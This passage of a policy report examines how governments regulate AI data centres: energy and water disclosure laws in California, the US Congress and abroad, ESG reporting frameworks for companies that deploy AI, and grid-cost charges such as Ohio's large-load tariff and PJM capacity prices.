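None of the federal bills is likely to become law in its present form. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Broadband Breakfast expects mandatory reporting to get serious consideration once Democrats take control of the House in January, because Barragán, who co-leads H.R. 9183, sits on one of the committees that would consider it. Getting a bill through the Senate may be harder. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on data centres' grid costs, which then stalled in the Senate.

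### General energy laws in other countries

A general energy reporting law can cover data centres. Australia's National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act 2007 applies to any company with a facility that uses at least 100 terajoules of energy a year, or about 28 million kWh. A data centre reaches that level with an average demand of just over 3 MW. The Clean Energy Regulator, a government agency, publishes totals for large corporate groups, so the public usually cannot see the figures for a single building. The act does not require companies to report water use.

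Japan's Energy Conservation Act requires companies whose energy use equals at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil to report to the government every year. In 2022 the government added data centres to the industries it benchmarks under the act, using PUE as the measure. In the United Kingdom, company law has required large companies since 2019 to state their energy use and emissions in their annual reports. These reports are public, but a bank's figure, for example, combines its data centres with its branches and offices.

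These laws treat a data centre like any other large energy user, which makes it harder for the industry to complain of being singled out. But they require company-wide totals, from which a town can learn almost nothing about the effects on its own grid or reservoir.

### What a 60 MW data centre would have to report

Suppose a private company plans a 60 MW AI data centre in a Californian city and expects it to run at 80% of capacity on average. It would use about 420,000 MWh a year (60 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours).

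Before the city could approve construction, the company would have to submit its water supply assessment, projected water use and workforce estimates and, starting in 2028, a drought plan. It would also have to estimate its yearly energy use, its on-site generation and the noise at the edge of the property. The company would give the water supplier a separate estimate before applying for a business licence, and would include the same estimate in its application to the city.

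Once the site had power, the company would send the Energy Commission the site's address, floor area and expected peak load. Every year after that, it would send the Commission the monthly energy figures. It would give the city the actual water figures at each licence renewal.

Residents might struggle to get these figures. AB 1577 forbids the Commission and local governments to disclose "energy consumption data for a specific data center customer", but does not define "customer". If the word means a company that rents space in the building, the building's total would still be open to the public. But it could also mean the data centre itself, as a customer of the electricity company, and then residents could be refused the 420,000 MWh figure. The two water laws make nothing confidential, so a resident could probably request the water figures under California's public records law, subject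 to its exemptions.

H.R. 9183 would add one yearly report to the EPA on the site's energy, water and pollution, and the public could read most of it online. If the same building hosted ordinary websites and no AI, it would still have all the Californian duties but not the federal one. The federal bill is stricter about large campuses because it counts connected sites as one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by putting up two 30 MW buildings side by side.

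Neither set of rules clearly covers the water that power stations use. AB 2619 asks for "total" and "direct" water use but defines only direct use, as water used on site. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the water consumed in generating electricity at 0.13 gallons per kWh in California and 2.1 in the Pacific Northwest, which relies heavily on hydropower. For 420,000 MWh, that comes to about 207 million litres in California and 3.3 billion in the Northwest. If the site had a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1.5, it would use 525 million litres on site. A report on direct use alone would leave out over a quarter of the combined total in California and more than four-fifths in the Northwest.

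### Reports on buildings, not models

Like the EU's database, all of these American measures require the operator to report on a building or site. If three AI companies rented the 60 MW data centre, its reports would not separate their shares of the 420,000 MWh. AB 1577 explicitly places the duty on whoever runs the whole facility, regardless of who rents space there. If a provider ran one model in ten data centres, its energy use would be spread across ten reports and combined with that of other users.

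The Markey and Beyer bill comes closest to the model, because its reporting would include "carbon intensity per task". The EPA would have to decide what counts as a task. If it counted every request as one task, a site that answers 90 text questions using one unit of energy each and makes 10 videos using 100 units each would report an average of (90 + 1,000) ÷ 100 = 10.9 units. That is about 11 times the energy of a text question and a ninth of the energy of a video. The average would not help the bank in the earlier example choose between two chatbots.

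Site reports would also leave some well-known claims about AI unsettled. *California data centers face water use disclosure rules as AI demand grows* (Dillard, 2026) reports that, while Newsom was considering the water bills, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that growing one Californian almond uses as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries. Checking this would require the number of queries a site handled as well as its water use, and California asks only for the water use. Altman also said that a very large modern data centre uses about as much water as an office building. The public could check that claim against California's water reports, if it can see them.

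### Objections and replies

Opponents of AB 1577 argued in a letter to lawmakers, *AB 1577 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), that monthly reporting was burdensome, impractical and a serious security risk to critical infrastructure. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill was a "very simple bill" that "merely requires transparency", according to Government Technology.

The complaint about cost was more reasonable in March, when the letter was written, than it is now. Lawmakers have since raised the threshold from 500 kW to 10 MW and told the Commission to try to avoid duplicate filings. At 10 cents per kWh, the 60 MW site would spend $42 million a year on electricity, so its operator surely tracks its consumption already. AB 2619 is harder to defend on cost, because a business with a small server building has to make the same water declarations as a giant AI site.

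The strength of the security objection depends on what a government publishes. A yearly water total would be of little use to a saboteur, but details of a site's backup power might help one. New Jersey's law appears to require publication of those details. The state could withhold them and still publish energy and water totals.

California's secrecy rules may satisfy companies worried about trade secrets, but they leave residents with very little information, because the public sees only totals. AB 1577 does give the Energy Commission figures for each site, which addresses a concern raised by Ethan Rarick, director of the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. He told lawmakers that regulators had been relying on aggregated figures, which made it hard to see how individual data centres affected the grid. The federal bill would let the EPA decide which figures were confidential.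 If the agency accepted broad confidentiality claims from operators, its public reports could contain almost as little detail as California's.

Business groups also argue that California's wider package of seven bills unfairly singles out data centres and could discourage building (Miller, *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*, 2026). The legislature anticipated part of this complaint by noting in AB 2619 that California has long required individual businesses to report water withdrawals that may affect local supplies. Similar resistance succeeded in Arizona, where bills for yearly audits and limits on cooling water failed after critics said that rigid water measures ignored the state's extreme summer heat (Western States Water Council, *Data Centers Topical Report*, 2026). The heat is a reasonable objection to a fixed limit, but towns still need water use to be measured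 so that they can prepare for summer peaks.

Environmental campaigners, by contrast, argue that the reporting rules don't go far enough. Ben Dziobek of the Climate Revolution Action Network told Nieto-Munoz that New Jersey's companies will report without any independent audit. Others called for a halt to construction, arguing that reports arrive after the damage is done. Dziobek's criticism is fair, and the federal bill partly addresses it by requiring enough detail for the EPA to check each report. The complaint about timing applies less to California, where developers must supply water and energy estimates before they build.

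Michael Kiparsky, a water researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the two Californian water laws "great progress" in *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use* (Kiparsky, 2026), but wants further improvements. Earlier that year, he and two colleagues published a report on regulating data centres' water use in California. It found that regulators had little information about individual sites or regions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Researchers Say Data Center Water Use Info Will Help Regulators* (2026), and it examined ways to obtain more and to require efficient use. Presenting the report, Berkeley's Center for Law, Energy & the Environment (2026) called for a coordinated effort to understand the industry's water use before it does irreversible harm.

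The new laws are not very coordinated. AB 2619 declares that standardised reports are necessary for water planning across the state, yet it has each site's actual water use reported to the city or county that renews the licence. It does not require local officials to pass the figure on to the state, or even to the water supplier. Anyone who wanted a total for California would have to collect the figures from each local government.

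## Environmental, social and governance accounts for an AI deployment

A company that only rents AI files nothing under the data centre reporting laws, even though it decides what the AI does and whom it affects. Supporters of wider reporting want such companies to record their AI's effects under ESG headings in the annual sustainability reports that many large companies already publish.

Large companies could start ESG accounting for AI fairly easily because they have staff who collect such figures, auditors who check them and investors who read them. In *AI and ESG* (2024), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ESG staff that they already had the knowledge and skills to deploy AI well. An ESG report can also cover harms that an electricity meter cannot measure. Luccioni and colleagues want every organisation in the chain, including businesses that only use other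 companies' models, to report AI's environmental effects in its sustainability disclosures.

An insurer with 200 claims staff might rent a language model that answers 10 million requests a year, some from customers asking about their claims and some from staff asking it to summarise files or draft decisions. The model's provider runs it in a cloud host's data centres, so the insurer owns neither the model nor the computers.

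### Sætra's framework and protocol

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a political theorist who has worked as a sustainability consultant, thinks the usual ESG standards let companies overlook what their AI does. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI*, Sætra (2021) gave the example of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which wrote industry standards for investors and had said that business ethics was unlikely to be material for technology companies. Yet bias, surveillance and manipulation are among the main concerns of people who study AI.

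Sætra's alternative starts from the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the climate. The company interviews people inside and outside the business, reads the research on AI's effects, and picks the goals that matter most to those people and that the company affects most directly. For each goal, it fills in a table of benefits and harms at three levels: micro (individuals), meso (companies, regions and groups of people) and macro (the whole economy or society). It also notes "ripples", which are effects that reach one goal through another.

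Under the goal on decent work and economic growth, the insurer might record higher profits from faster claims handling as a meso benefit. It might also have to record closer monitoring of its claims staff as a micro harm. If only large insurers could afford such systems and small ones closed, it could add a macro harm that also affects the goal on inequality. An ordinary sustainability report could mention the profits and omit the harms.

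Sætra tried the idea on Microsoft's sustainability reporting, after checking that it was neither unusually good nor unusually bad. Microsoft described how AI helped scientists to monitor glaciers, but did not weigh this against the emissions from AI that help to melt them. It also described using AI to detect deepfakes without mentioning that AI is used to make them. The article, which van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues reprinted in *Towards the Sustainability of AI* (2023), gives only the core of the framework. Sætra was still writing the full set of questions, and conceded that companies could use the goals as window dressing. That is a serious weakness, since the company itself chooses the goals and fills in the tables.

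In *The AI ESG protocol*, Sætra (2023) turned the idea into a format for company reports. The company first examines its AI and data "capabilities, assets, and activities". For the insurer, these might be its staff's ability to test the model, its archive of past claims, and answering 10 million requests. The report then has four parts: a description of the company's AI, a statement of its main impacts, the risks and opportunities, and a plan of action.

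In the Pondering AI interview *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra explained that reporting would have tiers. The first would apply to every company and cover matters such as total emissions and the make-up of its board. Further tiers would depend on a company's industry and particular activities, and the insurer's model would probably first appear there. Sætra wants companies to give short written answers to set questions alongside the numbers, because Google and Microsoft had combined uninformative figures with long accounts of their good works. The aim is to give shareholders enough information to punish companies that behave badly, since Sætra does not expect companies to behave well out of kindness.

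### The CSIRO and Alphinity framework

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and the fund manager Alphinity designed a framework for investors assessing a company from outside. Their report, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), draws on interviews with 28 listed companies, most of them Australian. About a third of the companies invited declined, some because they had done little with AI, so the 28 were probably ahead of the average. Even so, only 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI and 10% had published one. Interviewees constantly raised data privacy, but none identified human rights or modern slavery as a concern.

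An investor first looks up the company's uses of AI in a list of 27 across nine industries. Each use is rated for regulatory risk, environmental and social effects, and whether those effects could spread beyond the industry. According to Altiorem's summary of the framework, *Integrating ESG and AI*, most uses were rated medium risk. Energy and healthcare had two high-risk uses each, and eight uses, including credit scoring, posed risks to the wider system. This step lets an investor with hundreds of shareholdings set most of them aside.

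The investor then gives the company one point for each of ten governance indicators:

- **Board:** it has explicit responsibility for AI, and at least one director has strong technology experience.
- **Commitments:** the company has a public policy on responsible AI, special rules for sensitive uses, and targets.
- **Practice:** it has someone responsible for AI, a programme to raise staff awareness, AI rules within its ordinary business processes, and a record of incidents.
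- **Measures:** it publishes figures on how well it follows its policy.

A score of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate, and 8 to 10 strong. The insurer earns points for good management rather than good results, so it could score nine without knowing how much electricity its model uses or how many claims it wrongly refuses.

Companies with risky uses or poor scores go on to a third step, where the investor interviews their experts. This step has 42 questions under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, such as fairness and accountability, and the investor scores each answer from 0 to 5.

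The published example is a consumer company that uses AI to trace its supply chain and plans to use it in marketing and customer service. Both uses rate as medium risk, and the company scores five out of ten on governance. On closer examination, the company has not assessed the environmental or social impact of its AI. The investor should press it to publish a policy, assess social impacts, train its staff and disclose more about privacy. These requests might satisfy an investor worried about the share price, but they don't cover energy or water, and Elkington would also want an environmental account.

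In *Integrating ESG and AI*, the research paper behind the framework, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) compared it with four others. They found that only theirs covered all eight ethics principles and came with a practical toolkit. Sætra's protocol covered every ESG topic but, in their view, missed fairness, transparency and people's ability to contest a decision. Comparisons run by a framework's designers tend to favour it, but the toolkit is a real advantage for an investor who has to assess a company at short notice.

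Both designs have attracted some interest. Lee and colleagues report positive feedback from investors since they released the toolkit in April 2024. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), cites both as available tools. Such interest is thin evidence that either works. A proper test would score a group of companies, follow them for several years, and see whether the high scorers had fewer incidents and fewer upheld complaints.

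### What company-wide reporting law requires

Both designs are voluntary. The main compulsory system that uses double materiality is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which the EU cut back sharply in 2026 through the Omnibus I directive. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, the CSRD now applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a net turnover above €450 million. It also applies to non-EU companies with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU. MyBusinessFuture's *CSRD Omnibus 2026* says that about 90% of the companies previously covered are now exempt.

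The new thresholds apply to financial years that start on or after 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues. Large companies still waiting to make their first report will publish it in 2028, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026). ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026) reports that member states have until March 2027 to write the changes into national law. An insurer with 200 claims staff may well have fewer than 1,000 employees in total, in which case it has no duty to report.

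If the insurer is large enough, it will follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which the Commission revised in July 2026 (EUbusiness, *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses*, 2026). *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists two general standards, five on the environment, four on social matters and one on governance. None is about AI. The insurer might have to discuss its model under the standards on its workforce or customers, but only if it judged the effects material.

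The model's electricity use would be especially hard to find. The insurer's energy figure covers its own operations, so it leaves out a cloud host's computers. The emissions from those computers fall under purchased services in Scope 3. Companies often estimate that category by multiplying their spending by the average emissions per unit of spending for that type of service. An insurer that negotiated a 20% discount on its model would then report 20% lower emissions from it, even though the chips used as much power as before.

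Le Goff thinks the CSRD could encourage AI companies to compete on their environmental record, but criticises it for setting no penalties of its own and doubts that the data will be complete. A second EU law, on supply-chain due diligence, could make deployers check their data centre suppliers' environmental practices. Omnibus I has also narrowed the scope of this law. The law firm Eubelius reports that the due diligence law will apply from July 2029 and, among EU companies, will cover only those with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover.

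Outside the EU, many countries have adopted or are adopting the standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which use financial materiality. The ISSB took over SASB's industry metrics, and companies that apply its standards must consider them. In the 2023 version, software and IT companies report their total energy use, the shares from the grid and from renewable sources, and the water they withdraw and consume, with the share from regions short of water. They also discuss how environmental considerations affect their data centre planning. A model provider would report one total for everything it does. The metrics for insurers include no energy or water figures, but they do include the ratio of complaints to claims. That ratio might rise if the model handled claims badly, but it would not separate those claims from those handled by people.

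The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes the most widely used voluntary standards, which concern a company's effects on the world. They cover energy, water and emissions for the whole organisation. Companies also report energy intensity, which is energy use divided by a measure of activity they choose. A provider could report energy use per request, which would be very useful, but it could also report energy use per unit of revenue.

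California has two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 applies to American companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. It requires them to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million, except insurers, to report on climate risks to their finances. A federal appeals court suspended enforcement of SB 261 in November 2025. Neither law requires a separate figure for AI.

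### The insurer's ledger

A ledger for the model itself would have to draw on several companies' records:

| Heading | Line | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Number and length of requests | Insurer, from its bills; provider |
| | Electricity for answering them | Cloud host meters the servers; provider can estimate the insurer's share |
| | Electricity and water for cooling | Cloud host, for the whole site |
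| | Emissions from the electricity | Cloud host, for the whole site |
| | Water used at power stations | Nobody; regional averages allow an estimate |
| | A share of training the model | Provider |
| | A share of making the chips | Nobody in full; chip maker and cloud host hold parts |
| Social | Claims jobs lost or changed | Insurer knows its staff numbers; nobody knows how much is due to AI |
| | Time customers wait for a decision | Insurer |
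| | Wrongly refused claims | Insurer, if the customer appeals; otherwise nobody |
| | Unequal treatment of different groups | Insurer, if it records who belongs to them; otherwise nobody |
| | Leaks of customers' data | Whichever company suffered the leak |
| | Pay and conditions of people who prepared training data | Provider or its contractors |
| Governance | Who is responsible for the model | Insurer |
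| | Share of drafted decisions that a person checked | Insurer |
| | Incidents involving the model | Insurer; provider, for faults that affect all its customers |
| | Safety and accuracy tests of each version | Provider |
| | Rights to data and audits under the contract | Insurer |

The insurer could complete most of the governance lines now, but it has only some of the social figures and almost none of the environmental ones. Without outside pressure, it will probably publish a report that covers its committees and policies well but includes little about how the model affects anyone else.

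The insurer can sometimes fill the gaps marked "nobody" in the table. It could have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of refused claims, including those where the customer never appealed, and estimate how many refusals were wrong. If it did the same for claims that people had decided without the model, it would learn whether the model had made refusals more or less accurate. The jobs line is harder to fill in, because the insurer might have cut or added staff even without the model.

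Stinckwich and colleagues make a related proposal for AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods, which are open technologies that serve development. They recommend a small set of compulsory indicators, ways for people to seek redress, and "responsibility maps" covering the whole chain of organisations involved. The right-hand column of the ledger is a rough version of such a map.

### Company totals and supplier contracts

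The main objection to company-wide accounts is that their totals hide individual systems. If the insurer moves to a smaller office, its reported energy use can fall in the same year that its use of the model doubles. The provider's report does not show the insurer's share, because it combines all customers' requests.

Materiality makes this worse because the model may be a small part of the insurer's footprint, so the insurer can reasonably leave it out, and thousands of other deployers can do the same. Stinckwich and colleagues warn that generic disclosure misses effects spread across many organisations. Luccioni and colleagues suggest setting numerical thresholds for a system's environmental intensity and the scale of its use, with closer analysis for systems in the higher tiers. This would at least stop companies from deciding for themselves what is too small to report.

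Defenders of company accounts can reply that a customer can write data requirements into its contracts. The insurer could require its provider to report, every quarter, the energy and water used per thousand requests, the location of the data centres and the method of calculation. The provider would need similar terms with its cloud host. Luccioni and colleagues want both kinds of supplier to give customers detailed environmental data so that customers can do their own accounts. But Alphinity and CSIRO found that many of the companies they interviewed had not considered managing AI risks through procurement.

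European law may limit such contracts when the provider is small. Under Omnibus I, companies with fewer than 1,000 employees may refuse requests for sustainability data that go beyond a voluntary reporting standard, as MyBusinessFuture explains. That standard covers the company as a whole, so a figure per thousand requests would probably go beyond it. The largest providers don't have this protection, but their size lets them offer a mid-sized insurer only their standard terms. Insurers would have a better chance of getting the figure if they asked together, or if their regulator asked on their behalf.

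A provider might also agree to share its figures only in confidence. The insurer could then use them to choose a more efficient model, but it could not publish them for the people who live near the data centre. No supplier can tell the insurer how many customers were wrongly refused and gave up, so the insurer will have to find that out from its own files.

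## Charging developers and data centres for the costs they cause

If the insurer knew exactly how much carbon dioxide its model caused, it could publish the figure and carry on as before, because the emissions would still cost it nothing. Supporters of charges conclude that information is not enough and that whoever causes a cost should pay it. A charge also lets companies find the cheapest way to do less harm.

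### Pigou's rule

The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou set out the argument in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. A business expands until the last unit it produces only just covers what the business spends to make it. If that unit also harms other people, its full cost is greater than its value, and the business has expanded too far. Pigou proposed a tax on each unit equal to the harm one more unit does to others, which economists now call a Pigouvian charge.

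Let B(q) be the value an operator gets from using q kilowatt-hours, p the price of electricity and D(q) the harm to everyone else. Without a charge, the operator uses electricity until B′(q) = p. The best level for society, q*, is where B′(q*) = p + D′(q*), so the right charge is t = D′(q*). This is the marginal harm, which can be very different from the average harm. A new data centre may do other people little harm while the grid has spare capacity, but a lot once the utility has to build a power station.

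Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kWh and each kWh does 7.6 cents of harm. An operator will run a computing job worth 15 cents per kWh and make 5 cents, although the job costs society 17.6 cents. A charge of 7.6 cents per kWh would make the operator drop that job but still run one worth 25 cents, without an official having to decide which computing is worthwhile.

The 7.6 cents comes from a carbon calculation. A 100 MW data centre at full load uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 MWh a year. If the grid emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the site causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year. In 2023 the EPA's central estimate, which the federal government has since abandoned, put the harm from each tonne at $190. At that rate the site would owe about $67 million a year, or 7.6 cents per kWh.

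The EPA also gave a lower and a higher figure, which differ mainly in how heavily they discount harm to people in the future:

| Harm per tonne | Yearly discount rate | Charge on the 100 MW site | Charge per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 2.5% | $42 million | 4.8 cents |
| $190 | 2% | $67 million | 7.6 cents |
| $340 | 1.5% | $119 million | 13.6 cents |

The charge nearly triples when the discount rate falls by one percentage point, and economists cannot settle the right rate by measurement alone, because it depends partly on how much people today owe to people not yet born. This makes it very hard to set a charge that exactly equals the harm, but it is a weaker argument for charging nothing, since zero is below the EPA's entire range.

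The charge would also vary by place. On a grid that emits only 0.05 kg per kWh, the same site would pay less than 1 cent per kWh, so an operator would have a strong reason to build there. These figures are average emissions, though, and the power station that starts up to meet new demand may be much dirtier or cleaner.

A government should collect the charge only once. Several companies report the same tonne of emissions, so charging each of them would mean charging for the same harm several times. It would be simplest to charge the power station, which would pass the cost on to data centres and developers through its prices.

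### Ohio's minimum bill

Most of the charges that American states have introduced are for the grid. When a utility builds a line for a data centre, its regulator usually lets it recover the cost from customers over many years. If the data centre uses less power than it asked for, or never opens, the utility still has to pay for the line, and households and other businesses may have to cover the shortfall. Large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very big customers, are meant to prevent this.

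AEP Ohio, an electricity utility, stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023. Developers had enquired about some 30,000 MW, about three times the most its customers had ever used at once. In 2024 the utility proposed a tariff, and two groups offered rival settlements. Microsoft, Google and Amazon backed one, while AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted the second in July 2025, explaining that it protected other customers from the cost of underused investments (PUCO, 2025).

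The tariff applies to new data centres larger than 25 MW. Each month they pay for at least 85% of either their contracted capacity or their highest demand in the previous 11 months, according to the trade news site Utility Dive. The earlier minimum was 65%, as the law firm Vorys notes.

Suppose an operator contracts for 100 MW but never uses more than 60 MW, and the utility charges $8 a month for each kilowatt of demand. If the operator paid only for its peak demand, it would owe $480,000 a month. It would pay for 65 MW, or $520,000, under the old minimum and 85 MW, or $680,000, under the new one. Overstating its needs by 40 MW would add $200,000 to its monthly bill under the new minimum, compared with $40,000 under the old one.

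The contract lasts up to 12 years. In the first four, the utility bases its charges on 50%, 65%, 80% and then 90% of the contracted load, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*. The operator must also show that it is financially sound, and put up collateral if its credit rating is weak. Leaving early costs three years of minimum charges, or about $24.5 million in this example. Data Center Frontier's account suggests that operators can leave early only after eight years, so the fee would cover at least three of the four years then left. But power lines last for decades, so other customers still carry the risk that the data centre will close in year 13.

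Ohio has since added to these rules. In April 2026 the commission approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centres, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In August it ordered AEP Ohio to add further protections, according to Ford's *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* (2026).

A large-load tariff resembles a Pigouvian charge because it makes a customer pay costs that would otherwise fall on others. But it recovers only what the utility spends, so a data centre on a coal-heavy grid pays the same minimum as one that runs on hydropower.

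### Did the tariff filter out speculation or drive away business?

Developers became much more cautious once they had to commit money. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports that developers paid for engineering studies for only about 13,000 of the 30,000 MW and signed contracts for 5,642 MW. AEP Ohio presented this as proof that the tariff had eliminated speculative projects.

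The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replied that the 30,000 MW was never a real forecast, and that AEP had not reduced the forecast it gives to the regional grid operator. This criticism weakens the claim that the tariff removed over 24,000 MW of expected demand, but it does not show that the tariff failed, because a utility with thousands of megawatts of doubtful enquiries needs some way to find out which are serious. The association has also asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn the tariff, arguing in part that it singles out one industry.

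AEP Ohio had signed contracts for another 12,219 MW before the commission approved the tariff, more than twice what developers have signed for since. How well other customers are protected will therefore depend a good deal on the terms of those older contracts.

The most developed economic objection comes from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (Prabhakar, 2026) relies on a rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, that a utility should recover its fixed costs mainly from customers who will not change their behaviour much when prices rise. Households can hardly move to another state over a small increase, but a data centre developer can. High charges could therefore drive data centres away and leave households to pay for the whole grid.

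Prabhakar has a point about costs the utility would have anyway. If a line already exists and has room, even a customer who pays only part of its cost reduces everyone else's share. But Ramsey's rule covers how to share such common costs, and a new line built for one data centre is a cost of serving that customer. Making households pay for it would encourage developers to ask for lines that are worth less than they cost.

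Prabhakar also warns that AEP will build the infrastructure even if the data centres go elsewhere. That is a good reason for the regulator to examine AEP's spending plans, but an odd reason to drop the minimum bill, which gives the utility better information about how much to build. Prabhakar contrasts Ohio's 85% minimum with the 80% that AEP's sister company charges in Indiana, and notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed settlements there. This doesn't help the relocation argument much either, because those companies evidently accepted a minimum only five percentage points lower.

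The argument that data centres will leave the grid is more convincing. Prabhakar cites costs of $39 to $56 per MWh for large, efficient gas plants and $67 to $112 for the smaller turbines an operator might install on its own site. A connection to the regional grid can take four or five years, compared with 12 to 18 months for an on-site turbine, so many operators might choose the turbine even without the tariff. A high minimum bill gives them another reason. Operators that left would contribute nothing to the shared grid and probably burn more gas for each unit of electricity.

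### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress came close to backing such tariffs in 2026. The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would have added a new standard to a 1978 law on utility regulation. The committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), applies the standard to new data centre customers with peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site. Their rates would have to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any power station, transmission line or local equipment the utility needed to add to serve them. They would owe this money even if they ended their contracts early, and would have to provide guarantees or contributions before the utility built anything.

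States would have had to consider the standard but not adopt it. Each state regulator would have had one year to begin considering it and two years to decide. The text also exempts a state that has already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding on one or voted on one in its legislature, even if the state rejected the idea. Ohio would probably have been exempt.

The bill originally covered any customer of that size, but the committee narrowed it to data centres, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Google and Microsoft had supported the bill. A large company that already expects to pay its own grid costs loses little from such a rule, and may gain if the rule reduces local opposition.

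The House passed the bill on 16 September by 417 votes to 3. The next day, a senator blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent (Jones, 2026, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*). On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take it up, three votes short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favour.

Republicans accused the other Democrats of denying them a win before an election. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make payment compulsory. The bill's text supports his description. But a weak standard would not have stopped states from adopting stronger ones, so it is hard to see how blocking the bill protected electricity customers. The practical loss may be small. Howland (2026) reports in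 *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a move that states were already making.

Like the reporting bills, the Ratepayer Protection Act will lapse in early January unless the Senate acts first. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, published a rival plan in August and intended to push it if Democrats won the Senate, according to *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (Siegel, 2026).

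California had already considered a special tariff for data centres in an early version of SB 57, but the law that Newsom signed in 2025 only calls for the state's utility regulator to study whether data centres shift costs to other customers. That year the regulator also let the utility Pacific Gas and Electric connect very large customers under interim rules if those customers paid in advance for new transmission equipment.

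### Who pays now

The clearest signs that other customers are paying come from PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, stretching from New Jersey to Illinois and including Ohio and Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available when demand peaks in a future year, and electricity customers pay for those promises through their bills. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices for each megawatt per day:

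| Delivery year (from June) | Price |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

Temporary caps held down the last three prices. For a household responsible for 3 kW of peak demand, the 2024/25 price comes to about $32 a year and the 2028/29 price to about $356.

Data centres account for only part of this increase. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates their share by calculating what the auction would have cost without their demand. It attributes to data centres $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction and $29.4 billion (46%) of the cost of the last four, according to Utility Dive.

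The monitor's sums measure how much more everybody, including data centres, pays for capacity because data centres compete for the same limited supply. They are not a subsidy from households to data centres, because the money goes to the owners of power stations. The calculation also takes the supply of power stations as given. High prices should eventually attract new ones, but that may take a while. According to New Jersey's report, investors are wary because nobody knows how quickly data centres will grow or how PJM will change its market rules.

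Customers are also paying for data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction related to sites not yet built. PJM (2025) put the rise in forecast peak demand since the previous auction at about 5,250 MW, of which nearly 5,100 MW came from data centres. If developers have exaggerated their plans, as Ohio's manufacturers suspect, households are paying to prepare for demand that will not occur.

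National evidence is more mixed. Jones cites research from MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research, which found that the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 raised average retail electricity prices by 2.7% overall, 2.1% for households and 4.2% for industrial customers. By contrast, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that average inflation-adjusted prices generally fell in the states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024.

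Growth in electricity demand can lower prices by spreading a grid's large fixed costs over more sales. A utility that sells 10 TWh a year and has annual fixed costs of $1 billion must recover 10 cents of those costs per kWh. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the utility needs no new equipment, the amount falls to 8.3 cents. If serving the data centre adds $200 million a year to fixed costs, the amount stays at 10 cents, and if it adds $400 million, the amount rises to 11.7 cents. The effect on other customers depends on how much spare capacity the utility has.

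This largely reconciles Wiser and colleagues' result with the monitor's. Wiser and colleagues' data ended in 2024, before the high PJM prices reached customers in June 2025, and covered years when many grids still had spare capacity. Their result is also a correlation, and companies may have chosen to expand in states where power was getting cheaper. Virginia's legislative audit commission concluded in 2024 that data centres were then paying their share of costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

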